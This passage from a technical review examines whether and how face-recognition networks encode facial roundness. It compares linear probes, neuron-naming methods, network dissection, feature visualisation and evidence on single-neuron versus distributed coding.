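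For pose, differences of means worked well in two networks and less well in the third, which used the ArcFace loss. Regression weights turned the head as intended in only one of the three. For lighting, they worked reasonably well in one network, did little in another, and changed other facial features in the ArcFace network. Plesh and colleagues suggest that curvature explains the failures for pose. When they plotted the average templates for five head angles in two dimensions, the points formed a horseshoe in every network, and a straight line stays close to such a curve only over a short distance.

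Leroy and colleagues measured how straight such paths are over short distances. They generated images of 40 artificial people, changed one attribute slightly at a time, and recorded the direction in which each template moved. For templates that lay close together, they then averaged

1 − cosine of the angle between the two directions of movement

The result is 0 if changing the attribute always moves templates in the same direction, and 1 if the movements are at right angles on average. Of the eight attributes tested, head angle and age gave the lowest values, and lighting and contrast were among the highest. So pose moves nearby templates in fairly similar directions, even though its path bends over a wider range. Roundness was not one of the eight. A direction fitted to moderately round faces might not work for very round ones, which the experimenter can check by fitting separate directions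 to different parts of the range.

Plesh and colleagues came closest to reading out face shape, using a method that needs no labels. They cut out the lower face from each of 163 frontal photographs and blended it into each of the others, which gave 26,406 images. For each receiving face, they subtracted the average template so that what remained reflected the transplanted region. They then found the directions along which the resulting templates varied most. In the decoded images, the leading directions for the lower face seemed to control facial hair, the cheekbones, and the distance from nose to mouth.

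None of these is roundness. The method would probably have missed it, because the usual crop cut off the bottom of the chin and a transplanted mouth and chin can't reproduce the whole outline of a face. Plesh and colleagues also named the directions from decoded images of a single test face. Still, facial hair came out ahead of bone structure, which is striking because a beard is one of the things most likely to disguise a jaw.

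### Why a large weight does not mark a roundness neuron

A large weight in a probe for roundness doesn't show that a neuron encodes roundness. Suppose a network has two neurons, where neuron 1 responds to roundness plus lighting and neuron 2 responds only to lighting. The probe can isolate roundness by using neuron 2 to subtract the lighting from neuron 1, so neuron 2 can get a large weight even though it doesn't respond to roundness.

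| Photograph | Roundness | Lighting | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round face, bright | +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| Long face, bright | −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 |
| Round face, dim | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Long face, dim | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Neuron 1 by itself is a poor guide to roundness, with a correlation of only 0.45, because lighting affects it twice as much as roundness does. The best probe, with weights (1, −1), subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the lighting and gives the roundness exactly. The two weights are equal in size, even though neuron 2 contains no information about roundness. Its average is 0 for both round and long faces.

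Haufe and colleagues (2014) described this problem in brain imaging, where researchers were reading the weights of similar probes as maps of brain activity. Their correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, the table that records how much each neuron varies and how it varies together with the others. In the example, neuron 1 has a variance of 5, neuron 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The correction gives

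(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

Neuron 2 gets a weight of zero. The difference of means gives the same direction, since the round faces average (1, 0) and the long faces average (−1, 0).

So roundness has two directions here. The decoding direction, (1, −1), is used to read roundness from the activations. The encoding direction, (1, 0), is how the activations move when a face gets rounder and nothing else changes. The two directions coincide only in special cases, such as when all the neurons vary equally and independently.

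The distinction may also explain some of the failures that Plesh and colleagues attribute to curvature. They edited templates with regression weights, which are a decoding direction, but editing requires an encoding direction. Adding (1, −1) to the activations in the example would raise neuron 1 and lower neuron 2, a combination that no change in roundness produces. There is also a problem with their published formula, which moves the template by the weights multiplied by the desired change in the label. This changes the prediction by the desired amount only if the squares of the weights add up to 1. If they add up to 0.01, the prediction changes by only 1% of that amount.

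Haufe's correction can give a large entry to a neuron that only tracks a confound. Each entry in the corrected list is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's prediction. For an ordinary least-squares probe (λ = 0), this equals the covariance between that neuron and the roundness score in the fitting data, so the correction gives the same answer as checking the neurons one at a time and has the same weakness. If rounder faces in the photographs are more often bearded, a neuron that responds only to beards will get a sizeable entry, even though the probe may well have given it a weight of zero because it added nothing once the other neurons were included. A large probe weight isn't reliable evidence either, since it can belong to a neuron that only cancels noise.

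Better data help more than further algebra. An experimenter can render each face twice, once rounder and once longer, with everything else held constant. The average difference between the two sets of activations is then an encoding direction largely free of confounds. The head-pose data that Plesh and colleagues used had a similar advantage, since the same people posed at every angle.

Dong, Sun and Hu (2019), in *Face representation by deep learning*, estimated something close to encoding directions for face shape. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its surface appearance. The shape numbers came from the 68-point landmark scheme. They redrew the faces from these numbers, without hair, neck or background, and ran them through six recognition networks. Then they reversed the usual probe and predicted each neuron's activation from the 50 numbers:

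activations = T × face numbers + constant

Each column of table T shows how the activations change when one face number increases. Roundness would be some combination of the 25 shape numbers, so its encoding direction would be the same combination of their columns.

On test faces from two large collections, the predicted and actual activations of single neurons had an average correlation of about 0.6 in the four newer networks, including ArcFace. This corresponds to about 36% of the variance, so a linear description captures a substantial part of what these neurons do, but less than half. Dong and colleagues also recovered the 50 numbers from the activations. They showed the results as example images, which look similar to the originals, but gave no error for any shape number. Their figures also combine shape with appearance. The experiment makes it likely that aspects of the outline can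 be read linearly from the activations, at least in redrawn faces, but it doesn't show how accurately.

It may be possible to find both kinds of direction without labels. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas look for decoding directions by grouping activations that point the same way, then estimate an encoding direction to go with each. They also use the network's weights to steer the search towards concepts that influence its predictions. Their method recovered the true pairs in artificial data where these were known. On real vision networks, it often produced more interpretable directions than standard ways of breaking up the activations. Somebody would still have to recognise roundness among the results, and if round faces in the data tend to be male or heavy, there is no obvious reason why a method without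 labels would separate roundness from sex or weight.

### What a successful probe proves

If a probe predicts roundness accurately for new people, does better than a probe on the untrained network, and adds information beyond age, sex and weight, then roundness can be estimated from a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The network may still not use roundness to tell people apart.

An attribute that is easy to read from a network's activations may matter little for recognition. Terhörst and colleagues found that hairstyle, hair colour, beards and accessories were among the easiest attributes to predict, although a good recogniser should ignore them, while face geometry was only moderately predictable. In *Understanding Deep Face Representation via Attribute Recovery*, Ren and colleagues (2024) reconstructed attributes from templates and estimated how much each one mattered to the recogniser.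 According to Leroy and colleagues' summary of that work, the networks gave more weight to the jawline and facial proportions than to expression and head pose. The two studies compared different attributes with different methods, but their findings don't conflict, because a beard can be easier to read than a jawline and still be less important for recognition.

Distances between templates come a little closer to showing what the recogniser uses, because it bases its decisions on them. Leroy and colleagues compared pairs of people who shared an attribute with pairs who did not, and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of distance. A gap of 0 would mean that the attribute made no difference, and a gap of 1 that the distributions did not overlap. Every attribute fell well short of 1, so none divides the space into separate clusters the way identity does. The gaps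 were larger in FaceNet than in ArcFace, which fits with FaceNet's higher scores in the probing experiments. But this is still only a correlation. Two people with oval faces are also more likely to be of the same sex, and sex alone could bring their templates closer.

Even a feature that can be read from the template may have little effect on how the network compares faces. Roundness could account for only a thousandth of the variation between templates and still be perfectly readable, provided that the probe could cancel out the rest. Removing roundness would then barely change most similarity scores.

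## Can the right neurons be found by seeing what makes each one respond?

Testing what each neuron responds to can produce candidates, but it suits noses and eyeglasses better than roundness. It is the obvious alternative to using a probe's weights, which are an unreliable guide to single neurons. The method works well for things that are either in a picture or not, such as an aeroplane. Roundness is harder because every face has some degree of it and it has no specific location in the image. Most of the research below is on networks that classify objects or scenes, and it usually describes whole channels by their average or highest activation over the image.

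### Top-activating images

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a given neuron most. MIT CSAIL's *Peering into neural networks* describes an early version, from around 2015, in which online workers said what each neuron's ten strongest images had in common. For a face recogniser, it would be better to allow only one photograph per person, because otherwise the top ten could all show the same person.

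The images that activate a neuron most strongly mostly show whatever affects it most. Suppose a neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.6 with how dark the photograph is and 0.3 with how round the face is. Suppose also that darkness and roundness are unrelated and that all three follow bell curves. Among 10,000 photographs, the nine with the highest activations will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in activation. They will be about 2.0 standard deviations darker than usual (0.6 × 3.4) but only 1.0 rounder (0.3 × 3.4). A viewer would see nine dark photographs and might not notice that the faces are rounder than usual. A viewer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a neuron encodes roundness because its top nine faces are round, when they all belong to babies and the neuron is responding to age.

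Even if a neuron responds only to roundness, its top images don't show how it responds to other faces. The table gives the activations of two imaginary neurons for seven faces.

| Width / height | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The roundest of the seven faces activates both neuron A and neuron B most strongly. But A's activation rises with roundness across all seven faces, while B's is the same for every face except the roundest.

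Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a channel's top images matter in an object classifier. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a channel most strongly each mattered nearly nine times as much as an average image, but together they accounted for only 0.26% of the channel's total effect. The strongest tenth of images accounted for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images alone would not have revealed its response to the animals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) similarly reports that masking the highest activations changed predictions about as much as masking lower ranges.

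People also find it hard to predict a neuron's behaviour from the images that activate it most and least. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed online workers a neuron's nine strongest and nine weakest images, then asked which of two new images activated it more. They tested 767 neurons and channels from nine networks. The workers were right about 80% of the time when the two new images were also extremes. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. Most faces are much less extreme in roundness than those images were in activation.

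The remedy is to look at images from the neuron's whole range of responses, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did for curve detectors in *Zoom In*. These neurons respond to a curved line at a particular angle and are the closest well-studied comparison to a roundness neuron. The strongest responses came from images with curves at the expected angle, and moderately strong ones came from less perfect curves or slightly different angles. Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that the neurons did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. An equivalent test for roundness would use rendered faces that range from long to round. Later layers can also combine several curve detectors, and some combinations in the network that Olah and colleagues studied detect circles.

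### Network dissection

Network dissection replaces the person looking at pictures with a calculation. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of about 1,200 concepts, such as "cat", "leg" or "wood". For each channel, they enlarged the grid of activations to the size of the image and kept only the positions with activations in the channel's top 0.5%. They then compared this active region with the marked region for each concept:

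IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

IoU stands for intersection over union, and both are counted over the whole collection. If a channel is active on 100 pixels, noses cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. The channel is named after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

That is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Yet many of the names made sense to people. Bau and colleagues took the channels that people could interpret and showed raters 15 images for each, with the active regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of those written by people. *Artificial Neural Nets and the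 Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical, noting that even the best examples in the original work have an IoU of at most 30% and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel.

Some evidence suggests that single channels are a sensible place to look. Bau and colleagues used a rotation that preserves all the information to replace the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. If meaningful features lay in arbitrary directions, the rotation should have made little difference.

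Bau, Zhu and colleagues updated the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They used a second network to mark the regions for 1,825 concepts, and defined a channel's active region as the top 1% of its activations. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several of these concepts matched more than one channel. A channel with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. The aeroplane channel had an IoU of only 9%, but its peak activation could distinguish aeroplanes from other objects in a different photo collection with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

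Bau and colleagues then switched channels off to test whether the network depended on them. For each kind of scene, they ranked the channels by how much switching off each one alone reduced accuracy, and then switched them off in groups. The table shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
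| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 channels lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was general. Removing the 20 most important channels for each kind of scene left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that scene. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already proposed scoring a channel by its largest effect on any one class, because an average over all classes can hide that effect.

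The four most important channels for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these channels for their effect on accuracy and looked up their names afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a few channels can carry most of the information about a scene and that their names can fit the scene, but not that a channel's name is enough to predict what removing it will do.

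For faces, the method suits noses much better than roundness. A nose has pixels that somebody can mark. The nearest equivalent for roundness would be to mark the whole face in photographs of round-faced people and nothing in the others, and then a simple limit applies. When the active region is smaller than the marked one,

highest possible IoU = share of pixels in the active region / share of pixels in the marked region

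If noses fill 5% of the pixels in the crops, a perfect nose channel can score at most 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. If half the people have round faces and each face fills 60% of its crop, the regions marked as round cover 30% of all pixels. A perfect roundness channel could then score at most 0.01/0.30, or 0.03, which is too low for it to be named. A channel that followed the curve of the jaw would probably be named "chin".

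Later versions removed some of these restrictions. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gave separate names to several ranges of activation instead of naming only the highest. In principle, this method could name one channel "round face" at high activations and "long face" at low ones. Another method, INVERT, doesn't need regions. It scores each concept by the AUC, using the neuron's activation in place of a probe's output. INVERT could therefore use labels for round and long faces directly, although it would still reduce roundness, a graded property, to two groups.

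### Feature visualisation

A third method creates an image instead of searching for one. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and adjusts the image accordingly:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

The gradient is the list of those pixel effects. After many repetitions the image activates the neuron very strongly, and added penalties keep it from turning into noise. Olah and colleagues value this image as evidence of what causes the neuron to activate, because everything in it is there to increase the activation, whereas a photograph of a ski slope also contains much that doesn't affect the neuron.

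*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that these images can be completely misleading. The researchers built a neuron that responded to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation showed a doughnut. A small added classifier recognised artificial images with 99.5% accuracy and switched the neuron's input accordingly. Scrambling a whole layer's visualisations this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

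Few people would tamper with a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues' test on an unaltered network matters more. They used the final layer of an object classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" neuron captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

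They also proved that knowing which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, does not guarantee better predictions for other images than always guessing the midpoint of the neuron's range. This holds even if the activation never falls as the inputs rise. Neurons A and B in the earlier table show why, since both have the same extremes but behave differently in between. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that visualisations are usually uninformative. But in the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, visualisations helped people less than ordinary photographs did, and with the slightly less extreme test images, people who had seen only visualisations did little better than chance.

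To make the images more natural, newer methods search over descriptions rather than pixels. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, adjust the prompt of an image generator until its pictures activate the neuron strongly. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) compared both with their own system, *LINE*, which doesn't need gradients. DiffExplainer often reached the highest activations, but its images contained meaningless visual artefacts. LINE's images looked more natural and activated the neurons more strongly than DEXTER's on average.

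All three still look for a maximum, so the theorem applies to them too. They could also introduce confounds, because an image generator prompted for a very round face may well produce somebody heavy or very young. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, which seems right for roundness. A visualisation full of curved outlines would be a reason to test a neuron further.

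### Automatic naming

Since 2022, researchers have built several systems to describe neurons in free text. MILAN, one of the first, trained a small captioning network on people's descriptions of each neuron's top images, the ones that activate it most strongly. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to find the words in a long list that best match a neuron's top images. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) captions parts of the top images and has a language model summarise the captions. MAIA (2024) is an agent, a language model with tools for viewing top images, generating new ones and editing existing ones. In a face recogniser, such an agent could widen the jaw in an image and check whether a neuron's activation changed, which is closer to an experiment than captioning is.

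LINE starts with ten candidate names for a neuron and their scores. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation for those pictures becomes the name's score. The language model then also tries to summarise the best three names, and LINE picks the name with the highest score. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, the language model rather than the starting vocabulary supplied the final name for a quarter of the neurons.

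*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing such systems that also relies on generated pictures. It generates pictures from the proposed name and uses the AUC to measure how well the neuron's activation separates them from ordinary photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this on output neurons, whose correct names are known. The correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

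The table compares the 2024 results with those that Zaigrajew and colleagues reported in 2026. The first two columns of scores are for different samples of neurons from the same object classifier. The other columns are averages over six networks.

| Method | AUC, 2024 | AUC, 2026 | Average AUC, 2026 | Average correlation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | – | – | – |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
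| INVERT | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | – | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| LINE | – | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Neither comparison includes MAIA or a face recogniser. A software bug lowered the average for Describe-and-Dissect, and LINE has an advantage because it uses the same image generator as the benchmark. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE with a different generator, its score fell but was still the highest.

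The last column, the most important for roundness, gives the correlation across a collection of photographs between the neuron's activation and how well each photograph matches the name, as scored by a model similar to CLIP. LINE has the highest correlation, 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in activation. The true figure is probably higher, because the matching model adds noise. Still, a name can correctly describe what excites a neuron and be almost useless for predicting its response to an ordinary photograph.

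In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue for correlation as the standard. Most earlier studies checked a name only against the top images, which does not show whether other images that fit the name also activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues had people label images from across the whole range of activations. A full check would cost about $600 per name, and raters made errors on 13% of images even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 1% of the images show a lizard, that error rate produces about 15 false "lizard" labels for every correct one. Careful sampling and statistical correction cut the cost about 150-fold.

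In their comparison, the best descriptions came from the linear explanations that Oikarinen and Weng had introduced in 2024, ahead of newer systems built on language models. (The main tests of LINE don't include this method.) A linear explanation is a weighted list instead of a single name:

predicted activation = w₁ × (probability of concept 1) + w₂ × (probability of concept 2) + …

One such list began with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. A weighted list suits roundness better than a single name because it can include roundness even when its effect is minor, for instance in a neuron that depends mainly on lighting. Graded roundness scores could also replace the probabilities. The result would resemble the table that Dong and colleagues fitted to predict activations from measurements of face shape.

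Even a good description of what makes a neuron respond doesn't show what the neuron does for the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in language models. On most tasks, changing the neurons those descriptions picked out had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones.

### Starting from roundness instead

All these methods start with a neuron and are used to work out what it represents. Someone looking for roundness can instead start with the roundness scores and rank every neuron by how well it matches them. Both approaches can use the same table of scores, but the first compares features for one neuron, while the second compares neurons for one feature. Suppose the entries below are correlations.

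| Neuron | Dark lighting | Smiling | Roundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A naming method labels each neuron with the highest-scoring feature in its row, so neuron 1 is named "dark lighting", neuron 2 "smiling" and neuron 3 "roundness". But in the roundness column, neuron 1 scores highest and neuron 3 lowest, so the method gives the name "roundness" only to the neuron least related to it.

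Bau and colleagues used the second approach in their 2020 study, on a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked one layer's channels by how well each matched trees and removed the top 20. The area of trees in the generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. They chose the channels only by this match, so the result is better evidence for searching by concept than the ski resort experiment is.

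For roundness, the ranking would use the absolute value of the correlation between each neuron's activation and the roundness score over all the faces, since a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one. This approach is also much cheaper than the test used by Zimmermann and colleagues, because one set of scores for a few thousand faces serves every neuron in the network. They estimated that applying their test to all of the roughly 7,000 channels in one older network would cost about $25,000.

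Some neuron will always rank first, though, even if none responds to roundness. With 1,000 faces, the best of 512 neurons unrelated to roundness would have a correlation with it of about 0.10 by chance, and the best of 200,704 about 0.14. The experimenter should therefore rank the neurons on one group of people and test the highest-ranked ones on another. The experimenter can then use rendered faces to test whether a neuron responds to roundness itself or to something that tends to accompany it.

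Ranking also can't show what else a neuron responds to. Neuron 1 leads the list above but depends more on lighting than on roundness. The older methods can help with this. Looking at images from across a neuron's whole range is too slow for 200,704 neurons but easy for the top 20, and a linear explanation can estimate how much of each neuron's activation is due to roundness rather than something else.

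## Is a facial feature carried by a few neurons or by many?

Studies of recognition networks disagree. In one, a single neuron distinguished men from women almost as well as a whole layer. In another, the best of the template's 512 neurons would have been right only about 58% of the time, although together they did the task well. There is less evidence on face shape. The only single-neuron results for oval faces are close to worthless, but a test that neuroscientists developed for monkeys suggests that many neurons respond to the proportions of a face, usually along with other things.

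### Single neurons that predict an attribute

*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) examined DeepID2+, an early recogniser trained on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. Its template has 512 neurons, and a typical neuron is inactive for roughly half of all faces. For each attribute tested, the study looked for the neuron that best separated faces with and without it, using people who were not in the training data. For some attributes, the best neuron reached a balanced accuracy of about 97%. Some of these neurons were nearly always active when the attribute was present, and others were nearly always inactive.

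The neurons were strongly selective for sex, for several ancestry labels, and for children, old people, baldness and grey hair. They were less selective for youth, middle age and other hair colours. Sun and colleagues suggest that these are either hard to judge by eye or of little use for recognition, since the same person may look young in one photograph and middle-aged in another, or have different hair colours. None of these attributes describes face shape, but by the same reasoning, selectivity for roundness should fall between these two groups, because roundness is fairly stable but changes with weight.

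Sun and colleagues also replaced every activation with 1 if the neuron was active and 0 if it was not. Accuracy at matching pairs of faces fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%, so most of this network's information about identity lies in which neurons are active. A single on-off neuron can only divide faces into two groups, so if roundness is stored this way, the network would need several neurons that switch on at different degrees of roundness.

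Diniz and Schwartz searched the hidden layers, the ones between the image and the output, of a 50-layer recogniser called ResNet-50. They trained six copies of it on identities and looked for all 40 CelebA attributes. Some of these layers have more than 800,000 neurons, so they needed a quick way to rank them. They summarised each layer in eight weighted sums. The first gives each neuron a weight proportional to its covariance with the attribute, and each later sum does the same with whatever the earlier ones left unexplained. A neuron's importance is then

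importance of neuron j = √( m × Σ sᵢwᵢⱼ² / Σ sᵢ )

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer, sᵢ is how much of the attribute the i-th sum explains, and wᵢⱼ is neuron j's weight in that sum, scaled so that the squared weights in each sum add up to 1. The average squared importance is always 1, so a neuron with an importance of 3 contributes nine times as much as average. For the Male label, very few neurons had high importance.

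They took the eight highest-scoring neurons from every layer, chose the best one using one set of photographs, and tested it on another. The table gives accuracy for some of the attributes, with a network trained directly on the attributes for comparison.

| Attribute | Attribute-trained network | Best layer | Best channel | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.2% | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
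| Eyeglasses | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| High Cheekbones | 86.2% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Narrow Eyes | 85.6% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Oval Face | 73.7% | 60.4% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| Average of all 40 | 90.2% | 83.1% | 79.5% | 77.4% |

The results for Male and Eyeglasses are hard to explain away, though the Male neuron may really be responding to makeup or beards.

For Oval Face, the best neuron and the best layer both score about 60%, 12 points below the 72% or so that always answering "not oval" would probably score. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Diniz and Schwartz fitted their classifiers to equal numbers of oval and other faces, so the fitting didn't favour the more common answer. If the classifiers were equally good at both kinds of face, their balanced accuracy would be about 60%, close to the 62–63% that Terhörst and colleagues got from whole templates. But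 labelling a random 74% of faces "not oval", without looking at them, would also give an accuracy of 60.3%. The near-tie between neuron and layer therefore doesn't show that one neuron carries all the network's information about oval faces, because perhaps neither classifier picked up much information.

For Narrow Eyes, the best neuron scored higher than the best layer, which is another reason for caution. The neuron can't contain more information than the layer it belongs to. Compressing hundreds of thousands of neurons into eight sums, using only 2,048 photographs, probably lost some of the layers' information. The neuron's classifier may also have predicted "no" more often, which raises the score when a label is rare. A small gap between neuron and layer is therefore weaker evidence of concentration than it seems.

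In the middle layers, the eight best neurons predicted most attributes about as well as the whole layer did, but in the first and last layers they did much worse than the whole layer. Early neurons respond to only a small patch of the face, and using eight whole channels instead narrowed the gap there. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that neurons in the last layers begin to specialise in identities and that the information about attributes spreads out. If a recogniser has anything like a roundness neuron, the middle layers are the best place to look for it.

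### Templates that spread attributes thinly

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, found very different results in the template of a 101-layer recogniser trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They ran 22,248 face images of 3,531 people through it and calculated how much of the variation in each template neuron's activation was explained by identity, by sex, and by viewpoint (how far the head was turned to the side).

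| Property | Average share of variance | Highest share for any neuron | Neurons with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 76.1% | 100% |
| Sex | 0.45% | 4.1% | 71.5% |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 1.8% | 54.7% |

The last column makes sex and viewpoint look more important than they are. With this many images, an effect of sex that explains just 0.07% of a neuron's variance counts as significant. The figure for identity is a little inflated too, because dividing the images at random among 3,531 people would explain about 16% of the variance. Even so, identity explains far more of every neuron's variance than sex or viewpoint does.

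These results conflict with those for hidden layers. If a neuron's activations follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, the neuron for which sex explains 4.1% of the variance could classify sex correctly about 58% of the time. Sex would have to explain about 76% of a neuron's variance for it to reach 96.2% accuracy, as the neuron that Diniz and Schwartz found did.

Yet the template's 512 neurons together do contain this information. A linear classifier using all of them identified sex correctly for 91.1% of the images, and a linear probe predicted the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. Parde and colleagues then repeated the tests with random subsets of neurons. Accuracy for sex fell steadily as the subsets got smaller, and 32 neurons were too few to predict viewpoint at all. Identification held up much better with few neurons. A pair of images of the same person scored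 higher than one of different people 80% of the time with only four random neurons, and 72% with two.

Weak signals can add up to a strong one if they are mostly independent. If neurons are uncorrelated, the shares of the variation in sex that they account for add up, so 100 neurons with 0.45% each would account for 45%. All 512 would account for 230%, which is impossible, so the neurons must be correlated to some extent. But the correlations are usually weak, below 0.17 in absolute value for 95% of pairs.

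Parde and colleagues also found the directions along which the templates vary most and ranked them by the amount of variation. Information about identity lay mainly in the first 150 or so directions, about sex mainly between 150 and 200, and about viewpoint mainly beyond 200. The neurons' axes lined up about equally with all three groups, so each neuron carried a little information about identity, sex and viewpoint. A second network with a different design gave the same results.

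Sex can therefore lie along a single direction in the template and still be spread over hundreds of neurons. Parde and colleagues did not test roundness, but it could be encoded the same way.

### Why a template's axes may be arbitrary

One likely reason for the conflict is that the network's decisions don't depend on which way the template's axes point. A rotation R turns every template in the same way and preserves all lengths and angles:

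(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

The rotation leaves every cosine similarity and every match decision unchanged. The training loss depends only on angles, so it doesn't change either, provided that the rotation also turns the centres that represent the people on the training list. If the template is a plain weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, the network can produce the rotated version with different weights. Nothing obvious in training therefore favours the version in which a single neuron measures roundness. Parde and colleagues write that "any orthogonal basis is as good as any other".

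Take a template with two neurons, one for roundness and one for eye spacing, where 0 is average and 2 is high. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

new neuron 1 = (roundness − eye spacing) / √2

new neuron 2 = (roundness + eye spacing) / √2

The last column of the table shows the result of then applying a ReLU, a step common in hidden layers that replaces every negative number with zero.

| Face | Original | Rotated | Rotated, then ReLU |
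|---|---|---|---|
| Round, average eye spacing | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Average outline, wide-set eyes | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Round, wide-set eyes | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) | (0, 2.83) |

Without the ReLU, rotation doesn't affect recognition. The similarity between the first and third faces is 0.71 before and after. A probe can still recover roundness exactly, by adding the two new neurons' activations and dividing by √2. But neither neuron measures only roundness, since each responds just as strongly to the eyes.

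With the ReLU, rotation changes the result. The original activations contain no negative numbers, so a ReLU would leave them unchanged. After the rotation, it sets the −1.41 to zero, and the activation vectors for the second and third faces point in the same direction. Their similarity rises from 0.71 to 1, even though only one of the faces is round. A layer with a ReLU therefore has a privileged basis, meaning that its neurons' axes differ from other directions in a way that affects the computation. This makes it possible for single neurons to have their own meanings, but it doesn't guarantee that those meanings match human words.

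This explanation fits the studies fairly well. Diniz and Schwartz found their selective neurons in hidden layers. Sun and colleagues found theirs in a template, but its neurons were at or near zero for about half of all faces, as they would be after a ReLU. Parde and colleagues studied a template compared by cosine similarity. However, the studies used different networks, training sets and test photographs, any of which could have contributed to the different results. Rotation also doesn't obviously explain why single neurons became less informative in the last hidden layers of ResNet-50, which has ReLUs throughout.

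When Bau and colleagues replaced the channels of a hidden layer with random mixtures, the number of matching concepts fell by 80%. Repeating this experiment on a template would be a more direct test. If the template's axes are arbitrary, a random rotation should leave the number of selective neurons about the same.

For roundness itself, one could measure how widely its encoding direction d is spread. A standard measure is the participation ratio:

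effective number of neurons = (Σ dᵢ²)² / Σ dᵢ⁴

The result is 1 for the direction (1, 0) and 2 for (0.71, 0.71). For a random direction among 512 neurons, it is about 171. A value near 171 for roundness would suggest that its direction is no more aligned with individual neurons than a random one, while a value of 5 would mean that a handful of neurons carry most of the feature.

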